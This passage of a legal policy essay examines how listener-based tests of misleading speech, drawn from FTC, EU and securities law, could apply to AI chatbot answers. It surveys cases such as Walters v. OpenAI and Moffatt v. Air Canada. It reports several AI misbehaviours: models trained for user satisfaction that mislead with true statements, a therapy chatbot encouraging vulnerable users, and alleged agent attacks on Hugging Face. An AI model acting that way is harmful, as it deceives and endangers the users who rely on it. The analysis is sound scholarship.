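The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, has long had to judge claims that reach all sorts of people. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material. The Commission accepts that reasonable people can understand the same claim differently. If one of their readings is false, the seller is liable for it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. The Commission doesn't say what percentage counts as a significant minority, but it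 excludes outlandish mistakes, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC's approach protects listeners more than the Sixth Circuit protected Loyalty's investors. Under the FTC's approach, the investors would have needed to show only that their reading of the company's praise for its client was reasonable, without having to show that it was the better one.

When a claim mainly affects a particular group, or a seller aims it at one, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its example is terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. This rule could apply to the therapy chatbot. Two per cent of users may not be a significant minority, but they are the entire group that received encouragement. The company would not need to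 have targeted them, because the effect on the group is enough.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often works out what an advertisement implies by reading it, but for less obvious implications it requires evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska natives had made them by hand. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises the FTC for presuming what consumers expect, without such evidence, in a recent proposal on AI.

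Such a survey would be easy to run on the savings answer. A researcher could show it to 400 savers, add the launch date for half of them, and ask everyone how long the product has existed. If 45% of those without the date said more than a year, compared with 10% of those who saw the date, the omission would have misled about 35%, surely a significant minority. A regulator could run such surveys on the most common kinds of claim.

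The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses as its benchmark the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. National courts have to use their own judgement because the directive does not treat the average as a statistical matter. If a clearly identifiable group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them, courts consider the average member of that group instead. This foresight condition is hard to apply to the therapy chatbot, because its developer might not have known that the susceptible group existed. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have looked for one.

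The common law of misrepresentation between two parties fits a chat more closely than any of these rules for mass audiences. In his earlier article *Half-truths*, Langevoort notes that US courts define a half-truth the same way in private deals and in open securities markets, but seem readier to dismiss the market cases. He thinks the difference is often justified. A man selling land who warns the buyer about two planned roads, but not a worse third one, is speaking only to that buyer about that purchase. It is hard to see why he would mention the two roads except to make the buyer feel safe, since admitting something against one's own interest is a well-known way to win trust. A company's press release, by contrast, may be meant for its customers or staff, so investors who read it should not assume that it contains everything they would want to know.

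The savings chatbot resembles the man selling land because it answers one person's question about one decision. The saver isn't overhearing an announcement meant for others. Taking the listener test from open-market cases would therefore bring in a tolerance for omissions that Langevoort defends for reasons that mostly don't apply to chatbots. The land buyer could have asked about other roads, just as a saver could ask when the product launched, but the seller would still have committed fraud.

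### A test for the particular user

A chatbot often knows something about the user, so the test could be what a reasonable person in that user's position would understand. Suppose a saver mentions that she keeps €100,000 in an account at a bank, then asks whether money in a new account there would be protected. The chatbot correctly replies that a state scheme protects deposits up to €100,000. The limit applies to a customer's total deposits at the bank, so her new deposit would have no protection. The answer would mislead few other savers, but it would probably mislead her, and she had told the chatbot enough for it to avoid that.

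Ordinary people seem to think about reasonableness in a similar way. In the experiments reported in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants imagined the reasonable person by starting with the actual defendant and keeping their normal attributes. If the same approach works for listeners, the reasonable version of a nervous first-time saver would still be a first-time saver.

This does not help people in crisis whose inferences are not reasonable. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has not slept for four days and that his neighbours are poisoning him, then asks whether tap water can contain toxic substances. "Yes" is true, and most people would understand it as a remark about water in general, but he may well take it as confirmation that he is being poisoned.

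The common law has a partial solution, which the FTC cites in a note. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that this recipient is likely to because of his or her peculiarities. The rule concerns which facts matter, not what the listener infers, but one could extend it. An answer would then be misleading if it would mislead a reasonable person, or if the user's own words made it clear that it would mislead that user. Although the word "knows" seems to bring back the speaker's state of mind, an evaluator could check whether the chatbot had the information in the conversation.

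This kind of test would reduce users' privacy, because evaluators would have to read what users had revealed, often about their health or money. It might also change what information companies collect or keep. A bank might delete useful information about its customers if knowing more made it liable for more answers, or gather more if it could excuse an answer by showing that the customer was an expert. Restricting the test to the current conversation would reduce these problems, but it would also excuse a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and ignores what a user told it last month.

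Developers would also find it harder to predict which answers would be judged misleading. A developer can check once whether a standard answer would mislead an ordinary saver. If ten yes-or-no facts about a user could each change the verdict, the developer would have to consider 1,024 kinds of user. It would do better to test whether the chatbot accounts for important facts that users mention, such as the other account, than to approve answers in advance for every combination.

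Stereotyping is the most serious problem if the chatbot has to guess what kind of person it is addressing. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three leading models of the time were less reliable for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the US. A chatbot that adjusted its answers to such traits to make them clearer might give these users less information as well as simpler words. The guesses would also often be wrong, since age is a poor predictor of trust and people of the same age differ greatly in whether they check answers. Williams and colleagues' model used similar background information to choose whom to encourage. It is safer to rely on what users say about their circumstances than on the group they seem to belong to.

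Some users say they are experts. The FTC would let an advertiser assume that doctors know what doctors usually know, and a chatbot that explained everything to everyone would be tedious. But people can exaggerate their expertise, and treating a beginner as an expert is a worse mistake than the reverse. The beginner may put her savings into a product she has misunderstood, while an expert treated as a beginner only has to read an unnecessary sentence about the launch date.

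## The role of market prices in securities cases and the lack of one for AI speech

Investors differ from one another much as chatbot users do, but a court hearing a securities fraud case seldom has to examine them individually, because they all traded in the same market. The court can use the share price to presume that they relied on what the company said, as evidence that the statement mattered, and to help measure their losses. A chatbot's answers have no market price, so one could object that a listener test borrowed from securities law will not work for AI speech.

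### Presuming reliance

Investors who sue for damages under Rule 10b-5 must prove that they relied on the misleading statement, most directly by showing that they knew of it and traded because of it. Many of the shareholders who sued Basic over its denials of merger talks had probably never read the denials. Those who had would still have needed to prove what they would have done if Basic had told the truth. The shareholders also could not have sued as a group, because each would have had to prove reliance separately.

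In *Basic v Levinson*, the Supreme Court removed this obstacle with a presumption based on the "fraud-on-the-market" theory. Professional traders trade on what companies announce, so a false public statement affects the price. Anyone who trusts that price therefore relies indirectly on the statement. The Court quoted a description of the market as "the unpaid agent of the investor", which uses the available information to tell the investor what the shares are worth.

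A company can rebut the presumption. Basic's denials would not have affected the price if the professionals had known about its merger talks. A shareholder who saw through the denials but sold anyway because of political pressure to divest would not have relied on the price.

Justice White, joined by one other justice, dissented from this part of the Supreme Court's decision. He pointed out that many people trade because they think the price is wrong, and he doubted that shares have a "true value" apart from their price. The majority conceded in a footnote that it was somewhat odd to call a market efficient while saying that three denials had misinformed it for 14 months.

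Investors accused Halliburton of misrepresenting its asbestos liabilities. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the company asked the Supreme Court to abandon the presumption that investors who trade at the market price rely on public misstatements. The majority kept it because even critics of efficient-market theory accept that public information generally affects prices. To use the presumption, investors must show that the statement was public and material, that the market was efficient, and that they traded before the truth came out. But a company can defeat it before a judge allows a class action by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

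### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons. An event study estimates how much of one day's movement was a reaction to particular news. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, 2018) describes five steps. Suppose a company admits on a Tuesday that it overstated its sales, and its shares fall from $50 to $46.

| Step | Result |
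|---|---|
| Choose the day on which the news became public | Tuesday |
| Calculate the actual return | −8% |
| Estimate the return expected without the news | −1% |
| Subtract the expected return from the actual one | −7% |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns, 1.5% | about −4.7 |

We estimate the expected return from the share's past behaviour. If the share usually moves 1.25 times as much as the market, and the market fell 0.8% on Tuesday, we would expect the share to fall 1%. The remaining −7% is the abnormal return. Dividing the abnormal return by its usual daily variation gives the t-value, −4.7.

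If abnormal returns follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or 2.94 percentage points here. Experts usually treat anything outside that range as statistically significant, and Tuesday's fall is well outside it. But real returns don't follow the curve exactly. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* reports that the standard test performed poorly on US share data from 2000 to 2007, both raising false alarms and missing real effects.

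The same figures give a rough measure of loss. Seven per cent of $50 is $3.50, so someone who bought 100 shares shortly before the announcement and still held them could claim about $350. Someone who bought and sold before Tuesday would probably get nothing. As Fisch and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals* that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss, because the buyer may sell while the price is still inflated.

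### What prices fail to show

An event study can show that a price moved unusually, but not whether traders reacted sensibly or which of two simultaneous announcements they were reacting to. In a case that Fisch and colleagues describe, a drug company's shares rose 42% on the day of an allegedly misleading press release and fell 42% on the day of the correction. The company argued that other statements in the release and the correction had caused the changes, but the court did not think its evidence was enough to rule out an effect from the allegedly misleading statement.

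The usual 95% threshold also misses many real price effects. If the truth about a fraud lowers a share's value by 2%, and the daily standard deviation is again 1.5%, the measured effect will be statistically significant only about 27% of the time. The test would therefore usually miss a $200 million fraud at a $10 billion company. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* argues that the 95% standard comes from academic research and does not match legal standards of proof.

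When the test does detect an effect of this size, it overstates the effect. In the same example, the price falls large enough to pass the test would average about 3.9%, nearly twice the true effect. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019) conclude in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* that, for this reason, the price impacts observed in litigation systematically overestimate the effect on a firm's value. Companies therefore escape liability for many smaller frauds and may pay too much for those that courts detect.

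A misleading statement may also work by keeping the share price where it is. If investors already think a company is sound, false reassurance doesn't move the price, so an event study of the statement finds no effect. Investors then have to point to the fall when the truth emerges, and argue that the price would have fallen sooner if the company had been honest. Halliburton's investors made this argument about six later announcements. The trial court found that the company had disproved price impact for five, and let the class action proceed on the sixth.

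Investors suing Goldman Sachs made the same argument about general statements that had allegedly concealed conflicts of interest. SCOTUSblog's *Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court held that the generic nature of a statement is often important evidence about its price impact, and that the company has the burden of proving there was none. It quotes Justice Barrett's example of a company that expresses "faith in our business model" and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. Because the news is specific and the earlier statement is general, the news is less likely to have corrected the statement, so a fall in the price is weaker evidence that the statement had inflated it. Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute* (2023) reports that an appeals court ended the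 group claim in 2023 because Goldman had shown that its generic statements did not affect the price.

The judges had to consider what the statements conveyed before they could decide what the fall in the price proved, so the price was not an independent check on their reading.

### Reliance on a chatbot's answer

Suppose a saver receives the savings answer and puts money into the product ten minutes later. The transcript shows what the chatbot told her, and the bank's records show what she did next. Much like the buyers in older fraud cases, who dealt with the seller face to face, she doesn't need a market price to connect her to the statement.

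She might still find it hard to prove what she would have done if she had known the launch date. A randomised trial could measure how omitting the date affects a group. Suppose a researcher gives 500 savers the savings answer and another 500 the same answer with the launch date added. In the first group, 300 choose the product, compared with 200 in the second. The omission raised the proportion choosing the product from 40% to 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about six points.

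If learning the date never makes anyone more likely to choose the product, about 100 of the 300 chose it because of the omission. The trial can't identify them, so on this evidence alone there is only a one-in-three chance that any particular saver among the 300 relied on the omission. That is too low for a saver who has to prove that she probably did, but the trial result would give a regulator good reason to make the bank change the answer.

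In one respect, this evidence is better than a share price. A researcher who wants a more precise result can recruit more savers, whereas a company's bad news usually breaks once, which leaves the expert with a single day's return to interpret.

The main weakness of a trial is that people may choose differently when their own savings are not at stake, and it would be wrong to mislead real customers to find out. The bank's logs could provide an alternative. Because language models choose their words partly at random, two customers who ask an identical question may get different answers, only one of which includes the launch date. Comparing what such customers did next would be close to a randomised trial, but only if their conversations were the same up to that point. A customer who says she is worried may get a fuller answer, and she would probably have been more cautious anyway.

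Claims by large groups are harder because each of the bank's customers may have received different wording in reply to a different question, whereas Basic's shareholders all complained about the same three denials. A court could still presume reliance for customers who received essentially the same answer. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court cited two earlier decisions that had eased the proof of reliance without using a market price. *Affiliated Ute* did not require positive proof of reliance when someone with a duty to disclose material facts had withheld them. In *Mills*, shareholders challenging a misleading request for their votes did not have to prove that its defects had swayed the vote, because the request was an essential link in the transaction. A chatbot that customers had to use to open an account might be a similar link, although it is less clear that a court would treat a half-truth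 like the withholding in *Affiliated Ute*.

### Whether the omission mattered, and what it cost

A trial of savers' decisions would also be evidence of materiality. One appeals court, which Fisch and colleagues quote, held that in an efficient market, material information is information that alters the share price. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be information that alters what users do, though this would be too strict as a definition because a fact can be material under securities law without changing anyone's decision.

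Asking savers before and after the conversation how old they think the product is would show whether the answer misled them, but not whether they cared. Like belief misalignment and event studies, it would also miss false reassurance given to a saver who already thinks the product is old. The researcher could adapt the remedy investors use for share prices by telling her the launch date afterwards and seeing whether she still wants the product. But she might stick to her choice out of stubbornness, or change it because she thinks the researcher wants her to, so comparing her with savers who knew the date from the start would be better.

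Complaints come from customers with money at stake and can show a bank which answers to investigate, but they are poor evidence of how many people an answer misled. A saver who never learns the launch date may not realize she was misled, while one who loses money may blame an accurate answer. Ten justified complaints would mean 500 misled customers if one in 50 complains, but only 50 if one in five does. The bank would need a separate study to estimate that rate. It would also receive few complaints while the product was doing well, however misleading the answer was.

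Measuring loss is the hardest function of a market price to replace. An event study gives one figure per share that a court can apply to thousands of investors, but each saver's loss depends on what she would otherwise have done with her money. Suppose a misleading answer led her to invest €10,000, and she got back €9,000 a year later. If she would otherwise have kept the money in an account paying 2%, she would have had €10,200, so she lost €1,200. If she would have bought a fund that fell by 20%, the answer left her €1,000 better off. Liang and colleagues could estimate the harm from paltering in their simulated shop because they had specified what the shoppers wanted, which is information nobody has about real customers.

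If the bank sold the product itself, a refund would avoid most of this calculation. US securities law lets some people who bought shares through a misleading prospectus return them for the price they paid. But a refund would be little help to someone who followed bad medical advice from a free chatbot.

Under the reasoning in *Dura*, a saver who got all her money back with interest would have lost nothing, even though the answer misled her and exposed her to a risk she had not accepted. That is a reasonable limit on damages, but an evaluator should still count the answer as misleading. Otherwise, the chatbot's honesty score would depend on how the financial product performed.

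### No public record and no other traders

Anyone could read Basic's denials and compare them with what happened later. Usually only the user and the operator can see a chatbot's answer, so it fails the first condition for the presumption of reliance, which is that the statement was public. If neither keeps the transcript, nobody can apply a listener test. Asking the chatbot the same question again may not reproduce the answer, because the operator may have updated the model, and even the same model may answer differently. The lack of a record is therefore a more serious problem for the test than the lack of a market price. A regulator could require operators to keep records and let auditors sample them, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

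Markets also give investors some protection against misunderstandings. If enough professional traders know the truth, the price will reflect it, and someone who believes a false statement can still buy at a fair price. Companies can therefore raise a "truth on the market" defence, arguing that traders already knew what the statement had concealed.

The defence should not apply to chatbots. Suppose the launch date appears in a notice on the bank's website that every financial journalist has read. In an efficient market, that might be enough to correct a share price, but it does not help a saver who has read only the chatbot's answer, because no price conveys other people's knowledge to her. The notice should count in the bank's favour only if she could reasonably have been expected to see it, for instance if it was beside the chat window.

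### How much of securities law needs a market

The objection would be much stronger if courts used share prices to decide what statements mean. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2018) describes two cases where prices could not have settled that question. Vale and BHP Billiton jointly owned a company whose dam in Brazil collapsed in 2015, releasing toxic mining waste. Both had made vague statements about their commitment to safety, and investors sued both in the same New York court. One judge dismissed Vale's statements as puffery, while another thought BHP's could mislead a reasonable investor, partly because the company had stressed safety "over and over and over". Langevoort sees little difference between the two companies' statements. The judges disagreed about how a reasonable investor would understand such language, and they could not have resolved that by looking at a fall in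 either company's share price.

Fisch and colleagues recount that Daniel Fischel, a law professor whose work influenced *Basic*, favored a more thoroughly market-based approach. He thought courts needed to ask only how far false information had distorted the price, without separate inquiries into materiality, reliance, causation and damages. Nobody could apply that approach to a chatbot, whose speech has no market price, but the Supreme Court did not go that far. Investors still have to prove a material misstatement or omission, reliance and loss.

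Reliance is mainly a requirement for private claims under Rule 10b-5. The SEC can sue under the same rule without proving that anyone relied on a statement or that the price moved. Buyers who sue under Section 11 generally don't have to prove reliance either, although the statute uses share prices to calculate their damages. Courts could have dropped the requirement for private claims under Rule 10b-5 too. Fisch argues in *The Trouble with Basic* that lower courts had already recognised that it was inappropriate in impersonal markets, and that *Basic* retreated from their position.

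Other areas of law judge misleading statements where there is no share price. The FTC does so for advertisements, sometimes using surveys, and courts do so for private bargains such as the land sale in Langevoort's example.

| Part of a securities case | Does it depend on a market price? | What could replace the price for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement was misleading | No | Nothing needed, but someone must keep the transcript |
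| Materiality | No, though price movements can be evidence | Trials of users' decisions |
| One person's reliance | No | The transcript and what the user did next |
| A group's reliance under *Basic* | Yes | Possibly a presumption for users who received essentially the same answer |
| Loss under Rule 10b-5 | Usually | A refund, or a separate estimate for each user |

A regulator that only wants a bank to correct misleading answers could therefore adopt a "reasonable saver" standard, modelled on the reasonable investor, without finding a substitute for the share price. Lawyers seeking damages for thousands of users would need such a substitute. Randomised trials would provide only part of it, because a trial can estimate how many people an answer influenced but not what each of them lost.

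## How courts and regulators have judged AI speech

Courts and regulators have begun to judge what AI systems tell people. They usually ask what a reasonable person would have believed, but most also consider what the company behind the system intended or how careful it was.

### Steering and hallucinating

The broadest theory so far appears in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced its proposal in July 2026 and gave the public until the end of that month to comment. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final version would tell companies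 how the agency means to apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices, but it would not be binding law.

According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC believes AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Customers therefore expect answers that serve their objectives. A company may deceive them if it steers the system towards a different objective without telling them, even to comply with a state law. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

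The FTC considers a company's motives for deceiving people irrelevant. Yet it treats hallucinations differently, because they result from technical limits rather than design. A company could still face legal action for misstating how often its system hallucinates.

These positions are compatible because a motive is different from an intention. The proposal applies if a company steered its system, whatever its reason. Suppose a chatbot gives a saver the wrong launch date for a product. She believes the same falsehood whether the model made a mistake or the developer trained it to give that date, but the proposal covers only the trained answer.

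The distinction follows from what the FTC thinks companies have promised about what their systems *aim* to do. A hallucination doesn't break that promise, because an error doesn't show that the system was aiming at something else. The promise resembles the opinions in *Omnicare*, which were partly statements about the speaker's own mind. It means what a reasonable customer would understand it to mean, and it is true if the developer's purposes match it.

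| What lay behind the savings answer | Listener test | The FTC's theory about steering |
|---|---|---|
| The bank told the chatbot not to mention launch dates | Misleading | Probably deceptive, unless the bank disclosed it |
| Training on ratings had favoured reassuring answers | Misleading | Unclear |
| The chatbot had no access to the launch date | Misleading, unless the test excuses what the system could not have recognised | Probably not deceptive |

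The bank might still be liable in the bottom row. The savings answer is also a claim about a product the bank sells, and the FTC can treat a misleading sales claim as deceptive without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

A developer's purposes are much easier to investigate than a model's. The bank's instructions to its chatbot are written down, and a regulator can demand to see them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering and optimisation. Such records would provide more evidence of this kind, but a saver who has only one transcript does not have any of this evidence.

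The middle row is the hard case. When Liang and colleagues trained small models to satisfy users, the models more often misled people with true statements. Nobody chose those half-truths, so they resemble hallucinations. But someone chose to reward satisfaction, even though a saver who asks whether a product is safe wants the facts. A developer that knew about this effect and kept the same training would find it harder to blame a technical limitation.

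Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, wants the agency to keep the exception for hallucinations and extend it to "ordinary multi-objective optimization". That would protect developers who have to balance accuracy against safety and tone. It could also excuse half-truths that a model learned from ratings, and such half-truths may be more common than deliberate distortion.

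### The case for the proposal and against it

Sayyed agrees with the FTC that motive is irrelevant and that people who use AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it unexpected objectives. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC is concerned that people may pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda". Customers would have trouble spotting such an agenda because they usually see only their own conversations and can't tell what the model would have answered without the steering.

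Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC has assumed what customers expect. The FTC's principal evidence is that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them, a figure also reported in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they think developers trained it to do. Someone can rely on a chatbot while knowing that it balances accuracy against legality and politeness. The FTC concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives and that users often expect this.

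The FTC also treated different companies' slogans as a single promise by the whole industry. One was "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed considers puffery. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the slogans differ. xAI has advertised Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups also note that the FTC cites no survey or complaints, although it requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims.

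The FTC could fix this problem by showing people each company's advertising and asking what they would expect. Savers are unlikely to say they expect a bank's chatbot to hide launch dates, but their expectations about how a general chatbot handles a disputed historical question could vary much more.

The critics also say that "accuracy" has no settled meaning. A stated launch date for a product is either right or wrong, but Sayyed points out that a request for advice about a marriage has many defensible answers and no single best one. Public Knowledge and its partners go further and argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because every useful chatbot results from choices about which answers to prefer. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from ZwillGen, another law firm, makes a similar argument.

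This is a good objection to any rule that compares a steered model with a supposedly neutral one. It is much weaker against a listener test, which would compare the saver's belief about the launch date with the actual date. Sayyed suggests a similar revision, which would limit the theory to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint.

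The FTC's examples also lean in one political direction. They include "equity" and efforts to avoid unequal outcomes between groups, while a footnote exempts refusals to produce certain content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety rule also steers users away from what they asked for, so the FTC should treat it like an undisclosed ideological rule unless it has evidence that people expect one and not the other. He overstates the similarity, because someone who is openly refused knows that she has not received an answer. But a model that gave her a weaker answer for safety reasons without telling her could mislead her just as an ideological distortion could.

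Civil-rights and consumer groups object to the premise behind these examples. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) urges the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against answers about vaccines or the climate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects to the FTC becoming an "arbiter of truth".

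This worry comes from the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power over speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC may police commercial speech but that most chatbot answers are not commercial. Encyclopedias promised accuracy and impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was really "Fair and Balanced", because he would have had to evaluate the news itself.

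Szóka and colleagues also think motive matters, since they think speech counts as commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive. *Bolger*, the Supreme Court decision they cite, is less strict, and a motive to sell is different from a motive to deceive. They accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. Their objection is therefore strong for a question about history but weak for the savings answer, which a bank's chatbot gives to a potential customer.

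### An invented crime and a bereavement fare

Courts have had to be more specific than the FTC because people have sued over particular answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered ChatGPT's invented accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation.

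The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open links. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint, and he soon confirmed that the accusation was false.

She also gave other reasons, each sufficient on its own to rule for OpenAI. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had acted with actual malice, as a public figure must prove. He argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was itself careless, but the judge thought this would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it took. Walters had also suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

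*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reached the opposite result. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the airline did not apply the reduction after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained.

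A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable to a customer, Moffatt, for negligent misrepresentation over statements by its chatbot. Liability required an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care, and a customer who reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It did not have to determine what the chatbot believed or intended, and its focus on the airline's care resembles what Ayres and Balkin recommend.

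Neither decision binds other courts, but together they suggest that the same kind of error can mislead one listener and not another. Riehl had good reasons to doubt what he read. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, and the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The savings answer is closer to Moffatt's case, because the bank controls both the product and the chatbot.

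Later decisions have not settled on one test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims over her son's suicide, including one for deceptive practices, although the company's app carried a notice that everything its characters said was made up. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The same year, a court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim by Grok about how the campaign group Campact was funded. German law generally allows such orders without proof of fault.

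### Whose statements the states are challenging

American states have brought larger cases under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa, Arizona and six other states sued in October. The states complain about both what OpenAI told the public and what ChatGPT told its users, and the two kinds of complaint need different evidence.

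| Allegation | Whose statement or conduct | What a court would examine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers | The company's | The marketing, and how the product behaved |
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia | The chatbot's | Conversations, and what users took from them |
| ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it | The chatbot's | Conversations, and perhaps how OpenAI designed it |

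The marketing allegation that Kampmark (2026) describes in *Defective Products* is conventional. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* likewise presents that state's suit as being about ChatGPT's safety. A state could win on this point without a court finding any single chatbot answer misleading, because the conversations would serve only as evidence that the product was less safe than OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI might reply that "safe" is too vague to mislead anyone. The judges who considered the mining companies' statements about safety disagreed about much the same question.

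The allegations about conversations are less conventional, and not all of them concern deception. Coaching someone to hurt another person is terrible, but the advice may be accurate. Iowa also accuses the chatbot of pretending to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. Under an intent-based definition, the state would have to show that something was pretending. Under a listener test, it would have to show that a reasonable user, or a reasonable member of a vulnerable group, would believe the chatbot cared about them. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them.

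Florida had sued in June, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The state's attorney general also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". A court can investigate that state of mind in the usual way, because Altman is a person who can testify and whose messages it can read.

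The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The suit concerns almost nothing that a chatbot said to a customer. OpenAI's alleged assurance is an ordinary corporate statement, so a ruling on it would reveal little about how courts should read an AI system's own words.

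### "The objective, or the effect"

Legislators who have written rules for AI disagree about whether a harmful effect is enough without intent. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

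The words "or the effect" seem to make intent unnecessary, but "purposefully" seems to require it. The European Commission favours the broader reading in its 2025 guidelines. It treats a technique as deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people, and it recognises that a system can learn during training to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

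The ban is narrow because it requires significant harm. The savings answer might violate it if savers lost most of their money, but probably not if each of them earned slightly less interest. The ban therefore targets serious manipulation and could not serve as a general standard of honesty.

Texas adopted an intent standard in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Its rule on discrimination also requires intent, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove it. The Act has no general ban on misleading answers, so people who receive them have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

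If a company accidentally released a system like the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage a few susceptible users to do harmful things, the European ban could apply because of the effect on those users. But the company would probably not have broken the Texas rule, because it was aiming for good ratings.

Under an intent rule, a developer can be fairly sure of complying, however strangely its model behaves. But the developer may be safer if it doesn't look for problems, since continuing to sell a system after finding one looks more like intent. Texas partly offsets this by giving a defence to some developers who find violations through their own testing.

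### Warnings that cover every answer

*Walters* shows a weakness in the listener test. Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. If this notice made it unreasonable to believe them, no answer could mislead a reasonable listener, and companies could excuse almost anything a chatbot said with a short disclaimer.

But a general warning should not much affect a reasonable listener. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about products and 50 are wrong. Savers who read a notice under every answer learn that some are wrong, but not which ones. Someone who took the notice fully into account would still be 95% confident in each answer and would reasonably believe most of the wrong ones. Now suppose the chatbot marks 80 particular answers as uncertain, and 40 of those are wrong.

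| Answers | Number | Wrong | Confidence a saver should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, with the general notice | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
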